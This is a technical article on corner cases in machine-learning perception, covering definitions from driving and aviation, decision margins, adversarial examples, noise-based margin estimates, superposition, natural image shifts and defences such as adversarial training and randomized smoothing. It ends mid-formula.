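# Corner cases in machine-learning perception: why small input changes cause unsafe behaviour, and how representative corner cases are found

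## What a corner case is and what counts as a small change

In machine learning, a corner case is an input on which a trained model fails, or would fail after a small change. The term comes from hardware and software testing, where it means a rare combination of input values. Corner cases matter most in perception, the part of an AI system that turns camera images, radar or sound into a description of the world, because cars, aircraft and hospital equipment act on that description. A model can score well on thousands of ordinary test images and still have corner cases that those images did not cover.

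Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, cite a collision between a Tesla and a white trailer standing across the road. They attribute it to the car's deep-learning system, which failed to handle the trailer's white colour against a brightly lit sky and its high ride height. Trailers and bright skies are both common. The model might have handled a darker trailer, or the same trailer under cloud, correctly.

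### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier is a function that takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a score for each possible answer. The model outputs the answer with the highest score. Suppose a model classifies the road ahead as "clear" or "blocked". For most images, one score is well above the other, but for some inputs the two scores tie. These inputs form the decision boundary, which separates the inputs classified as clear from those classified as blocked. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary.

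A high score does not guarantee a wide margin, because the margin also depends on how quickly the scores change as the input changes. Where they change steeply, a model can give "clear" a score of 99% even though a very small change to the input would switch its output to "blocked".

A near-boundary corner case is an input that fails, or would fail, because its margin is narrow. The trailer may instead be an atypical corner case, which is unlike the data the model learned from. The model may be quite confident but wrong about such an input.

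### Measuring the size of a change

A margin is a distance, so its size depends on how distance is measured. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, each usually scaled from 0 to 1. One measure of distance is the largest change to any single number. Another is the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes.

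Two changes with nearly the same overall length can differ greatly in their largest change. Raising every number in the photograph by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, brightens it too little for anyone to see. The largest change is about 0.004, and the overall length is 1/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 1.5. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives an overall length of about 1.7, but the largest change is 1, the maximum possible.

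Adversarial examples are inputs changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, describes how researchers use these distance measures to build them. The attacker usually keeps the change below a set limit on one of the distances. Some attackers instead alter as few pixels as possible, in the extreme case only one.

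Many changes that a person would call slight are very large by any of these measures. Shifting a picture of thin black and white stripes sideways by the width of one stripe turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest change the format allows, yet the picture still shows stripes. Rotating a road scene by three degrees also changes pixel values sharply along every hard edge. Fog shifts all the pixels towards grey, and affects distant objects more than near ones. An engineer would naturally measure changes like these in degrees of rotation or metres of visibility.

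Houben and colleagues separate robustness to adversarial changes from robustness to common corruptions such as weather and sensor noise. They suggest that adversarial robustness might be more a matter of security than of safety, and call robustness to common corruptions highly relevant to safety. That seems right for a car on a public road, where fog is much more common than attacks. Distance bounds are still useful because a computer can check them. In practice, then, a change counts as small if it stays within a stated bound or if a person would say that it leaves the correct answer unchanged. The second criterion covers fog and rotation but depends on human judgement.

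### Four definitions

Ouyang and colleagues build their definition on the small change. Their set of corner cases is

{ x : DL(x + perturbation) ≠ label(x) }, with 0 < |perturbation| ≤ ε

where DL gives the class that the deep-learning model outputs, label(x) is the true class of x, and ε is a small constant. They want the set to take in inputs that the model already gets wrong as well as inputs that it gets right only just, though when they test their detection method, a score of how unusual an input looks to the model, they count only the inputs that the model gets wrong.

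The formula does not specify how to measure the size of the perturbation or which perturbation has to cause the error. If some perturbation is enough, every input with a margin below ε is a corner case. If every perturbation must cause an error, the only corner cases are inputs that the model gets wrong along with their whole neighbourhood. That excludes inputs near the boundary, which cannot be the intention. A third reading requires a typical perturbation to cause the error, and it gives a much smaller set than the first. A random change of size ε to the photograph above spreads over 150,528 directions, so its component towards the boundary is typically about ε/388 (388 is the square root of 150,528). If an input has a margin of ε/10 and the boundary is roughly flat nearby, a well-aimed change of size ε easily pushes it across, but practically no random change of the same size does. An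 engineer worried about attackers therefore needs the first reading, although the third is better for studying camera noise.

The formula compares the output for the changed input with the original input's label, so it also assumes that the change doesn't alter the correct label. This assumption is safe only while ε is small. A large enough change turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, and the formula then counts the correct answer, 8, as a failure.

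Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, leave the model's errors out of the definition and look only at the training data. They were reacting to schemes that sort corner cases by example. One such scheme treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, they point out, although the BMW and Daimler systems that can take over the driving under set conditions operate exclusively in traffic jams. In their definition a new input x with label y is a corner case if and only if

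P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. They then split the cases in two. In a semantic corner case, the label and some part of the image have probability near zero, but the image as a whole looks familiar. In a covariate corner case, the whole image has probability near zero while its label is a known one. For a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes without bad weather or aeroplanes, an aeroplane on the road is semantic and fog is covariate.

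Schmidt and colleagues note that, under this definition, fog stops being a corner case once foggy images join the training set. This is true even if the model has not got any better at fog. The definition is also hard to apply literally, because no two photographs match pixel for pixel, so almost every new one has probability zero under a finite set of old ones. Applying it requires a probability estimate that treats similar images as alike and a threshold for "near zero", and Schmidt and colleagues' detector has to supply both.

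Neither of these definitions takes account of whether the input matters. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) had already put that into words, defining a corner case as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". A more general definition turns relevance into a number. For a classifier it comes to this: x is a corner case when

min over answers a of Σ w(x, y, c) · loss(a, y) · P(y | x) > τ

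The sum runs over the possible true labels y. P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the input, loss(a, y) is the penalty for answering a when the truth is y, and w is a weight for how much this input matters in the context c of the task. The engineer chooses the threshold τ. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one 0, and the model assigns 70% to "no pedestrian" and 30% to "pedestrian". The best answer is then "no pedestrian", with an expected loss of 0.3. If the weight is 10 when the spot is just ahead of the car and 1 when it is far off, and τ is 1, only the near scene is a corner case, because it scores 3 and the far one scores 0.3.

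The rule is sensible for finding inputs that would improve the model if the training data held more of them. Its weakness is the relevance weight, which Schmidt and colleagues consider ambiguous. They also object that the dependence on a particular model makes corner cases harder to identify. The probabilities are a worry too, because nobody supplies the true label in a running car. P(y | x) therefore has to come from a model, and a model that is confident and wrong produces a low expected loss.

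In aviation, corner cases are defined relative to the operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of ranges and combinations of conditions in which a system should work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes the ODD by parameters, each with a lowest and a highest allowed value. An edge case is an input with exactly one parameter at either limit. The paper defines a corner case as having "at least one" parameter at a limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. But it also calls the categories disjoint and places feasible corner cases at the vertices of the ODD, where limits meet (for instance, the corners of an aircraft's permitted speeds and altitudes), so "at least two" is the reading that makes sense. The paper adds infeasible corner cases, in which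 each value is allowed but the combination falls outside the ODD.

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, uses the terms "edge case" and "corner case" differently. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, an edge case is a situation that is rare on one parameter, and a corner case is rare on each of at least two. Rare situations are often also at a limit, but a situation can be one without the other. For example, a car standing at a red light has a speed of zero, which is the lowest value in its range and one of the most common. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) combines the two ideas by describing edge cases as statistical outliers that lie on the boundaries of the ODD.

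The aviation wording may still change. EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until August 12, 2026. Kaakai and colleagues wrote their terms for the standard ED-324, which the aviation standards body EUROCAE (2026) lists as under development.

### Five inputs compared

The table's example is the "clear or blocked" model running in a car. Its ODD has two parameters, visibility of at least 200 metres and a sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon. All the scenes below concern the next 50 metres of road, so each has a weight of 10, and τ is 1. For the small-change definition, the table uses the reading in which one perturbation is enough. The aviation column stretches its definition slightly by applying it to a car, though Kaakai and colleagues think their terms are general enough for other fields.

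| Input | Wrong within ε? | Rare in training data? | Weighted loss above 1? | Two conditions at their limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White trailer against a bright sky, unlike any in training; model gives 98% to "clear" | Yes, wrong already | Yes | No (0.2) from the model's own probabilities; yes (10) with the true label | No |
| Ordinary empty street; 99% to "clear", but a well-aimed change of size ε flips the answer | Yes | No | No (0.1) | No |
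| Light aircraft on the road, none in training; 97% to "blocked", wide margin | No | Yes | No (0.3) | No |
| Cyclist half hidden by a van, many similar scenes in training; 60% to "blocked", margin just above ε | No | No | Yes (4) | No |
| Stopped car at 200 metres' visibility with the sun at 5 degrees, many similar scenes in training; 98% to "blocked", wide margin | No | No | No (0.2) | Yes |

No input has a yes in every column, and four of the five have exactly one. Two teams using different definitions could therefore search the same data for corner cases and produce lists with no cases in common.

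The trailer is the only row in which the model is wrong, yet the weighted loss that the car could compute for itself is 0.2, the same as for the stopped car, which the model handles well. A tester who has the true label gets a loss of 10. The light aircraft shows a smaller problem. It counts as semantic only if the labels name objects, because "blocked" is a common label even if "aeroplane" is a rare one.

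Under the broad definition at the start of this section, the trailer and the ordinary street are corner cases, and the other three rows are good places to look for one. Houben and colleagues similarly define corner cases as inputs that produce unexpected or incorrect behaviour. In their view, a rare input may challenge a model, but rarity does not make it a corner case.

### Wrong outputs and unsafe ones

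An output is wrong when it differs from the true answer. Whether it is also unsafe depends on what happens next. In a vehicle, the next two stages are planning, which picks a path and a speed, and control, which operates the steering and brakes.

A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If its camera delivers ten images a second and the model misses a pedestrian in one of them, the car travels 1.4 metres before the next image corrects the error, and a planner that combines the last few images may not react to the miss at all. If the model misses the same pedestrian for two seconds, the error in each image is the same, but the car travels 28 metres, which is more than it needs to stop on a dry road. Other errors don't affect the braking however long they last, such as labelling a bus as a lorry. Errors on the cautious side can also hurt people. A detector may report the person in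 an advertisement on the back of a van as a real pedestrian, and the hard braking that follows is dangerous if a truck is close behind.

Harm can also occur when perception makes no mistake. A child behind a row of parked cars is not in the image, so a model that reports only the cars is correct. Schmidt and colleagues treat such situations separately because the solution lies in the vehicle's behaviour, in this case driving past slowly. EASA's glossary has a related distinction between errors and failures. A failure is an occurrence that stops a component from functioning as intended. An error may cause a failure but is not itself one.

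Some researchers therefore record what an error leads to. *A-Eye* (2022) uses a vehicle that two people can control and defines a corner case as the moment when someone has to intervene. It treats this as a sign that the segmentation network (a model that assigns every pixel to a class) has perceived the situation poorly. Houben and colleagues describe a simulator-based detector that compares the vehicles' true positions with those perceived by the driving software, and keeps the runs that end in conflicts such as collisions. Both methods are closer to measuring safety than an error count is, but neither measures harm exactly, since a nervous driver intervenes early and a simulated collision depends on how the other simulated cars drive.

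### Two senses of "representative"

Nobody can test every corner case, so engineers want a set that represents the rest. Its mix of cases can match what the system will encounter in use, or it can cover every distinct kind of failure.

EASA defines a representative dataset as one in which the distribution of key characteristics is similar to that of the actual inputs in the intended application. Suppose thick fog makes up 0.1% of a car's driving. A test set of 10,000 images that matches this distribution would contain about ten foggy ones. If the model fails on a fifth of all foggy scenes, it has roughly a one-in-ten chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of getting all ten right, in which case the tester sees no problem. A test set with 1,000 foggy images would expose the weakness, but its overall error rate would be a poor estimate of the error rate on the road unless the tester weighted the fog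 result back down to 0.1%.

EASA uses a separate word, completeness, for the covering sense. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the entire space of the ODD. Completeness concerns coverage of conditions, not failures, and a model can fail in two unrelated ways under the same condition. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) first tests a set of simulated near-collisions between aircraft for representativeness, and engineers add more data if there are gaps. Only then does it check for completeness, by confirming that every relevant combination of parameters is present. How much coverage is enough remains unsettled. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) notes that EASA requires the necessary level of completeness, but that the process for demonstrating it is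 still undetermined.

Either kind of set relies on one more property. A test checks single inputs, and a single input can stand for its neighbours only if the model treats them alike. EASA's name for this is stability of the model:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

The formula means that whenever two inputs are less than δ apart, the model's outputs for them are less than ε apart. Here ε limits the change in the output, whereas Ouyang and colleagues use it for the change in the input. The formula doesn't include the true label, so a model that outputs "clear" for every input is perfectly stable.

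Whether a model can meet the condition everywhere also depends on whether f returns scores or a final answer. If f returns the final answer, a model that gives both answers somewhere cannot meet the condition everywhere, because two inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary can be arbitrarily close and still get different answers. If f returns the scores, the condition is achievable and useful. When every score changes by less than ε, the leading answer can change only if its lead is smaller than 2ε. A tester who knows that the condition holds at x, and finds a lead of at least 2ε there, therefore knows that every input within δ of x gets the same answer.

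## Image classifiers: why a slight change can flip the answer

Research on how image classifiers respond to small changes relies heavily on two public datasets. ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes, and most networks take them at 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 32-by-32-pixel pictures (3,072 numbers each) in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets 94.78% of unaltered test pictures right, but none when an attacker can change each number by up to 8/255. Researchers call accuracy under attack robust accuracy, and always state it for a particular bound on the change.

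### Many small pushes in the same direction

Early speculation blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a plain weighted sum already has the problem. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the n numbers in a picture by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" otherwise. Adding a change η to the picture x gives

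w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

so the score moves by w · η. If no number may change by more than ε, the most damaging change to a cat picture lowers every number with a positive weight by ε and raises every number with a negative weight by ε. All n terms then pull the score down together. If the weights have an average size of m, the score falls by εmn.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down by ε. If every weight has size m, the score changes by the sum of n independent terms of +εm or −εm. Most of these terms cancel, so the sum has an average of zero and a typical size of εm√n. The aligned change therefore moves the score √n times as far as the random one, or 388 times as far for a photograph of 150,528 numbers, although both changes alter every number by ε.

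If each weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the aligned change moves the score by 5.9 and a typical random change moves it by 0.015. The aligned change is enough to turn a cat picture with a score of 3 into a "dog", while a random change would have to be about 200 times its typical strength to do the same. The factor of 388 is the maximum and occurs when all the weights are equal in size. If nine-tenths of them were zero and the rest equal in size, the factor would be 123, the square root of 15,053.

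A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but many networks behave almost like one over short distances, because designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. The gradient then takes the place of the weights. It gives, for each number in the picture, how fast the training loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) rises when that number increases. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

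η = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The researchers tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. That is a large change, but the digits are almost black and white, and people still read them easily. A small deep network got 89.4% of the adversarial digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The researchers also trained a network on digits with random changes of +ε or −ε, and it still got 86.2% of the adversarial digits wrong. This is to be expected, because the effects of random changes tend to cancel, so the noise seldom pushes in the harmful direction.

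The linear argument compares two kinds of change but doesn't establish how far ahead the right answer starts. A photograph can line up with the weights just as an attack does. In the example above, a picture that was white wherever the weight was positive and black elsewhere could score around 750, and an aligned change of 1/255 would hardly matter. To tell whether a classifier is fragile, its actual leads have to be measured and compared with εmn.

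### From noise errors to the nearest boundary

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) examines how often a network errs on copies of a picture with added Gaussian noise, and what that error rate implies about the picture's margin. Gaussian noise adds to each number in the picture an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

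Suppose the decision boundary near the picture is flat and lies at a distance d. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference, so only the part of the noise that points straight at it counts. That part follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, however many numbers the picture has. The answer flips when this part exceeds d. If μ is the error rate and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, then

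μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, and the nearest error is 2.33σ away.

The noise vector is much longer, typically σ√n, because its squared length is the sum of n squares that average σ² each. The table gives both distances for σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%.

| Numbers in the input | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
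| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 (a 224 by 224 photograph) | 38.8 | 0.23 |

For an input of only three numbers, the nearest error is further from the clean input than a typical noisy copy is. For the photograph, the nearest error is 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. It is 0.23 away from the clean picture, less than a sixth of the distance produced by brightening every pixel value by 1/255, a change too small to see. A network that correctly classifies 99% of heavily noisy copies can therefore still misclassify an image that is almost identical to the clean picture.

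Ford and colleagues tested whether real boundaries are flat enough for this to apply, using several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and pulls the picture back inside the allowed bound after each one. For most pictures, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the flat-boundary prediction. For one ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.08 changed the answer to "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, it found an error at only 0.024, so a margin estimated from one class's error rate can be far too large.

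By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the boundary's shape. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as possible, so bending it can't move them farther away while keeping the error rate at, say, 1%. The theorem doesn't cover the clean picture at the centre, so evidence that the boundary is flat near that picture has to come from experiments.

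Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had found the same effect without noise. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 500-dimensional space and had radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack that moved points only along their own sphere found errors on the inner one, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

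A short calculation shows how errors can be both rare and close to a typical point. The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so in n dimensions each coordinate has a typical size of 1/√n. Almost every point is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as the pole. If the errors form a cap around the pole that covers a share μ of the surface, the cap starts at a height of about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, which is also roughly its distance from a typical point. Gilmer and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of the same share of errors has a greater average distance. With n = 500 and one error in ten million points, the distance is about 5.2/22.4, or 0.23.

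The result limits networks that make some errors, but doesn't show that errors are inevitable. A simpler network, better suited to spheres, learned the task perfectly when the researchers kept giving it new points throughout training. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out that real photographs, unlike points on a sphere, aren't spread evenly in all directions and may lie near a much thinner, structured set.

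Salvatore and colleagues measured that difference by starting from random noise and adjusting it until a network gave one class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and counted the directions in which the resulting images varied substantially. By this measure, natural CIFAR-10 pictures of one class vary in about 10 directions. The images produced this way for the ordinary network varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and nearly all of them looked like noise to a person. Because the region of images that the network assigns to a class extends in almost every direction, it passes close to almost every picture, including pictures of other classes.

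Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust had around 250. This is a correlation. The 90% confidence threshold also makes the comparison somewhat uneven, because robust networks usually give only 60% to 70% confidence to pictures they classify correctly. Still, the result suggests that something similar to the crowding in the sphere experiment occurs in networks trained on photographs.

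### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Geometry explains how near the errors are, but not why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another that was trained separately. If errors were just accidents of each network's boundary, they would rarely coincide.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks learn real patterns that people can't see. For a task with labels y of +1 and −1, they define a feature f as any function that turns a picture into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

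E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A texture too faint for people to notice may occur more often in pictures of cats than of dogs. Ordinary training rewards a network for using that texture to tell them apart. An attacker who erases it from a cat picture, or adds a texture typical of dogs, may then change the network's answer even though a person still sees the same cat.

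Their central experiment used adversarial examples as training data. They altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different, chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. A dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole dataset looked mislabelled. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of the original, correctly labelled test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all pictures from one class got the same wrong label, so the features a person would recognise consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%. The slight alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class. Two networks trained on similar data would both learn such patterns, which explains why attacks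 transfer from one network to another.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works like this, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to count the exceptions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. An attack that uses real patterns in the data should affect the copies too, while one that exploits a quirk of a single network should barely change their output. Among successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 1/255, 64% moved the copies' output less than a tenth as far as a real picture of the other class would. With a bound of 8/255, 0.2% did.

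The quirks were also unstable. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made adversarial examples that did not affect the copies, then flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured them slightly at random. The original network then classified about 86% of them correctly, but it still misclassified about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples after such changes. A new network trained on the examples that did not affect the copies learned practically nothing about real pictures.

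So fragile patterns explain most strong attacks, and quirks of the individual network explain many of the weakest ones. This matters for finding corner cases because the weakest successful attack sets a picture's margin. Part of any list of near-boundary corner cases is probably specific to one set of trained weights and would change if an engineer retrained the network.

### Too little data

Networks might drop the fragile patterns if they were trained on enough examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that, for a simple kind of data, learning to withstand attacks can take far more examples than learning to classify unaltered inputs. For such data, the gap holds for every training method and type of model, and they found a similar gap in experiments on standard image datasets. This helps explain why a network can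 withstand attacks on its training pictures but not on new ones.

According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), how much extra data robustness requires depends on how the data are distributed. Training for robustness can lower a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that in two simple settings this loss can first increase as the data grow, contrary to the conventional view that more data reduces it. They also worked out when the loss begins to fall.

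These results concern training that aims at robustness, but there is evidence that more pictures alone would not make an ordinary network robust. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes and could approximate training on unlimited data. With that training, mistakes on ordinary test images clustered near the true boundary, where people also find the images difficult. Adversarial errors still occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues' first sphere network likewise made adversarial errors after seeing 50 million different points. Their perfect network had a design that matched the problem, so unlimited data seems to help most when the network can easily represent the right answer.

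### Features that share the same units

A more recent explanation looks inside the network. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across several units. Researchers call this superposition. It works well as long as only a few features are active at once, but the patterns overlap. If h is the layer's activity, a_j the strength of feature j and v_j its pattern, then reading off feature j gives

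v_j · h = a_j + sum over the other features i of a_i (v_j · v_i)

When features overlap, each one adds a little to the readings for the others, and the sum of these contributions is called interference. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with a "cat" feature by 0.2. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.01 to the reading for "cat", but raising all 50 by that amount adds 0.5. Small changes to many features can therefore add up to a large change, just as in the linear argument about pixels.

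Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in miniature networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the training data, the networks packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced the packing. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of this robust training, and only indirectly. They trained a separate model to split the network's activity into individual features and found that it did so more accurately for robust versions, which suggests less overlap.

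In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that squeezed many classes through a narrow layer. They predicted the most damaging input change from the overlaps between classes. This change pointed in almost the same direction as the one PGD found, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When the layer had as many units as classes, the overlaps disappeared, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

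One proposed explanation for why attacks transfer between networks is that the networks arrange their features similarly. When the training data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement, 98% of attacks on one network also worked on another, compared with 5% when the arrangement was free to vary.

The superposition account fits a full image classifier less well unless the researchers narrow the classifier's last layer. In a network for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when the last layer had two units, but 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues therefore say that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

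*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects interference to fragile features. In a miniature network with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, training against attacks made the network drop exactly the 70 faint ones, which left fewer features to pack into the network. This match is partly a result of the setup, because Elimadi made the fragile features fragile by scaling them to a thirtieth of the strength of the others. It is not yet known whether the same thing happens in a network trained on photographs.

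The explanations therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The noise formula gives an engineer a rough distance to the nearest error. Fragile patterns and overlapping features concern the direction of that error, and the results on data concern why training doesn't remove it. None of them has been enough to produce an image classifier that resists attack as well as a person does.

### Small changes that nobody designed

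Most images that a deployed classifier processes have not been altered by an attacker. Around 2018, researchers began to measure how slight changes that occur naturally affect networks' performance.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested how often moving a picture by one pixel changed a network's top answer. They gave six ImageNet networks 1,000 pictures each. In one test they cut a random square from each photograph, then cut the square again one pixel further along the diagonal. For five of the six networks, the answer changed in 5% to 14% of cases. In another test they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, which changed the answer in 11% to 29% of cases. They applied the same shift to every picture, without searching for one that would change the answer. Other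 slight changes had similar effects on individual pictures. For instance, a barely visible change in an otter's posture sharply reduced one network's score for the right class.

The result is puzzling because these are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position. When the picture moves, the map of filter responses should move with it, and the sum over the map should stay the same. But to save computation, most networks keep only every second position at several stages. If a filter responds strongly at only one position, a small shift can move that response from a position that is kept to one that is discarded. After several such stages, one of the tested networks kept one position in 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 was certain to leave the output unchanged. Azulay and Weiss found that blurring the maps before discarding positions and training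 on more shifted pictures both help, but only partly.

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) used video as their source of small changes. They compared one frame from each of 3,139 videos with up to ten frames before it and ten after, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four people checked the pairs and discarded about a fifth, mostly because something had visibly moved or blurred. To pass the stricter of two tests, a classifier had to label every remaining frame in the set correctly. Across 45 classifiers, accuracy on this test was a median of 16 percentage points lower than on the single frames for one dataset and 10 points lower for the other. Training on noisy pictures did not noticeably help.

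Those drops are easy to misread because small failure rates per frame add up over a set. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of failing, a set of 20 would contain at least one failure 18% of the time. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best classifiers lost only about 3% on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. For a car that combines several frames, the 3% figure is more relevant. The strict test is better for finding videos in which some nearly identical frame fails.

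Weather, blur and camera noise are larger changes, but they usually leave the right answer clear to a person. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the standard benchmark for them, with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on the corruptions they could apply, and its average accuracy was 45.0%. Training with Gaussian noise raised the average to 52.6% but lowered accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. They also found that accuracy depended on how the benchmark's pictures were stored. At the heaviest level of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network was right 57% of the time when they added the noise directly, but 10% of the time on the published, compressed pictures, which look almost the same to a person.

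These figures describe networks from 2019 and earlier, so they don't indicate the error rate of a current model. But attacks still work on networks without a defence. Crawford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, tested in 2026, had 0.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. Training on captioned pictures instead of fixed classes doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Salvatore and colleagues examined CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise and varied in over 135,000 of 150,528 directions. The same was true of the images it matched strongly to a string of random letters. Many later vision-language models are far larger than the version of CLIP tested, so the result may not apply to them.

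### Two defences and what they cost

In adversarial training, an attack alters each batch of training pictures within a fixed bound, and the network trains on the altered pictures with their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack and cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later versions use PGD, a stronger but slower attack.

Crawford and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 show the drawback. The last row of the table is for a network trained in the ordinary way on pictures rebuilt to contain mainly robust features, a method Ilyas and colleagues had introduced.

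| Training | Unaltered pictures | Bound 3/255 | Bound 8/255 | Bound 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary, on rebuilt pictures | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 6.3 percentage points and raises it by about 61 points on pictures altered by up to 8/255. Most of that protection is gone when the limit is doubled to 16/255. The rebuilt pictures help only against weak attacks, because the new network learns fragile patterns from them again.

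All the robust figures come from a single type of attack, PGD, and a different one might find errors that it missed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore scores networks with several strong attacks. One of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues took from it reaches 71.07% accuracy under attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. More than a quarter of these small, simple pictures can therefore still be misclassified after a change that people barely notice.

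Training a network to resist attacks can also make other failures worse. On the most severe contrast change, Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinarily trained network. Results for fog were similar. An engineer concerned mainly with weather could therefore make a system less reliable by adopting this defence.

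Randomized smoothing makes use of the link between noise and distance. To classify a picture, a computer adds Gaussian noise to many copies, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. Suppose that answer has a probability p under the noise. Moving the picture by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the probability falls furthest if the boundary is flat and lies straight ahead. Even then it falls only to

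Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

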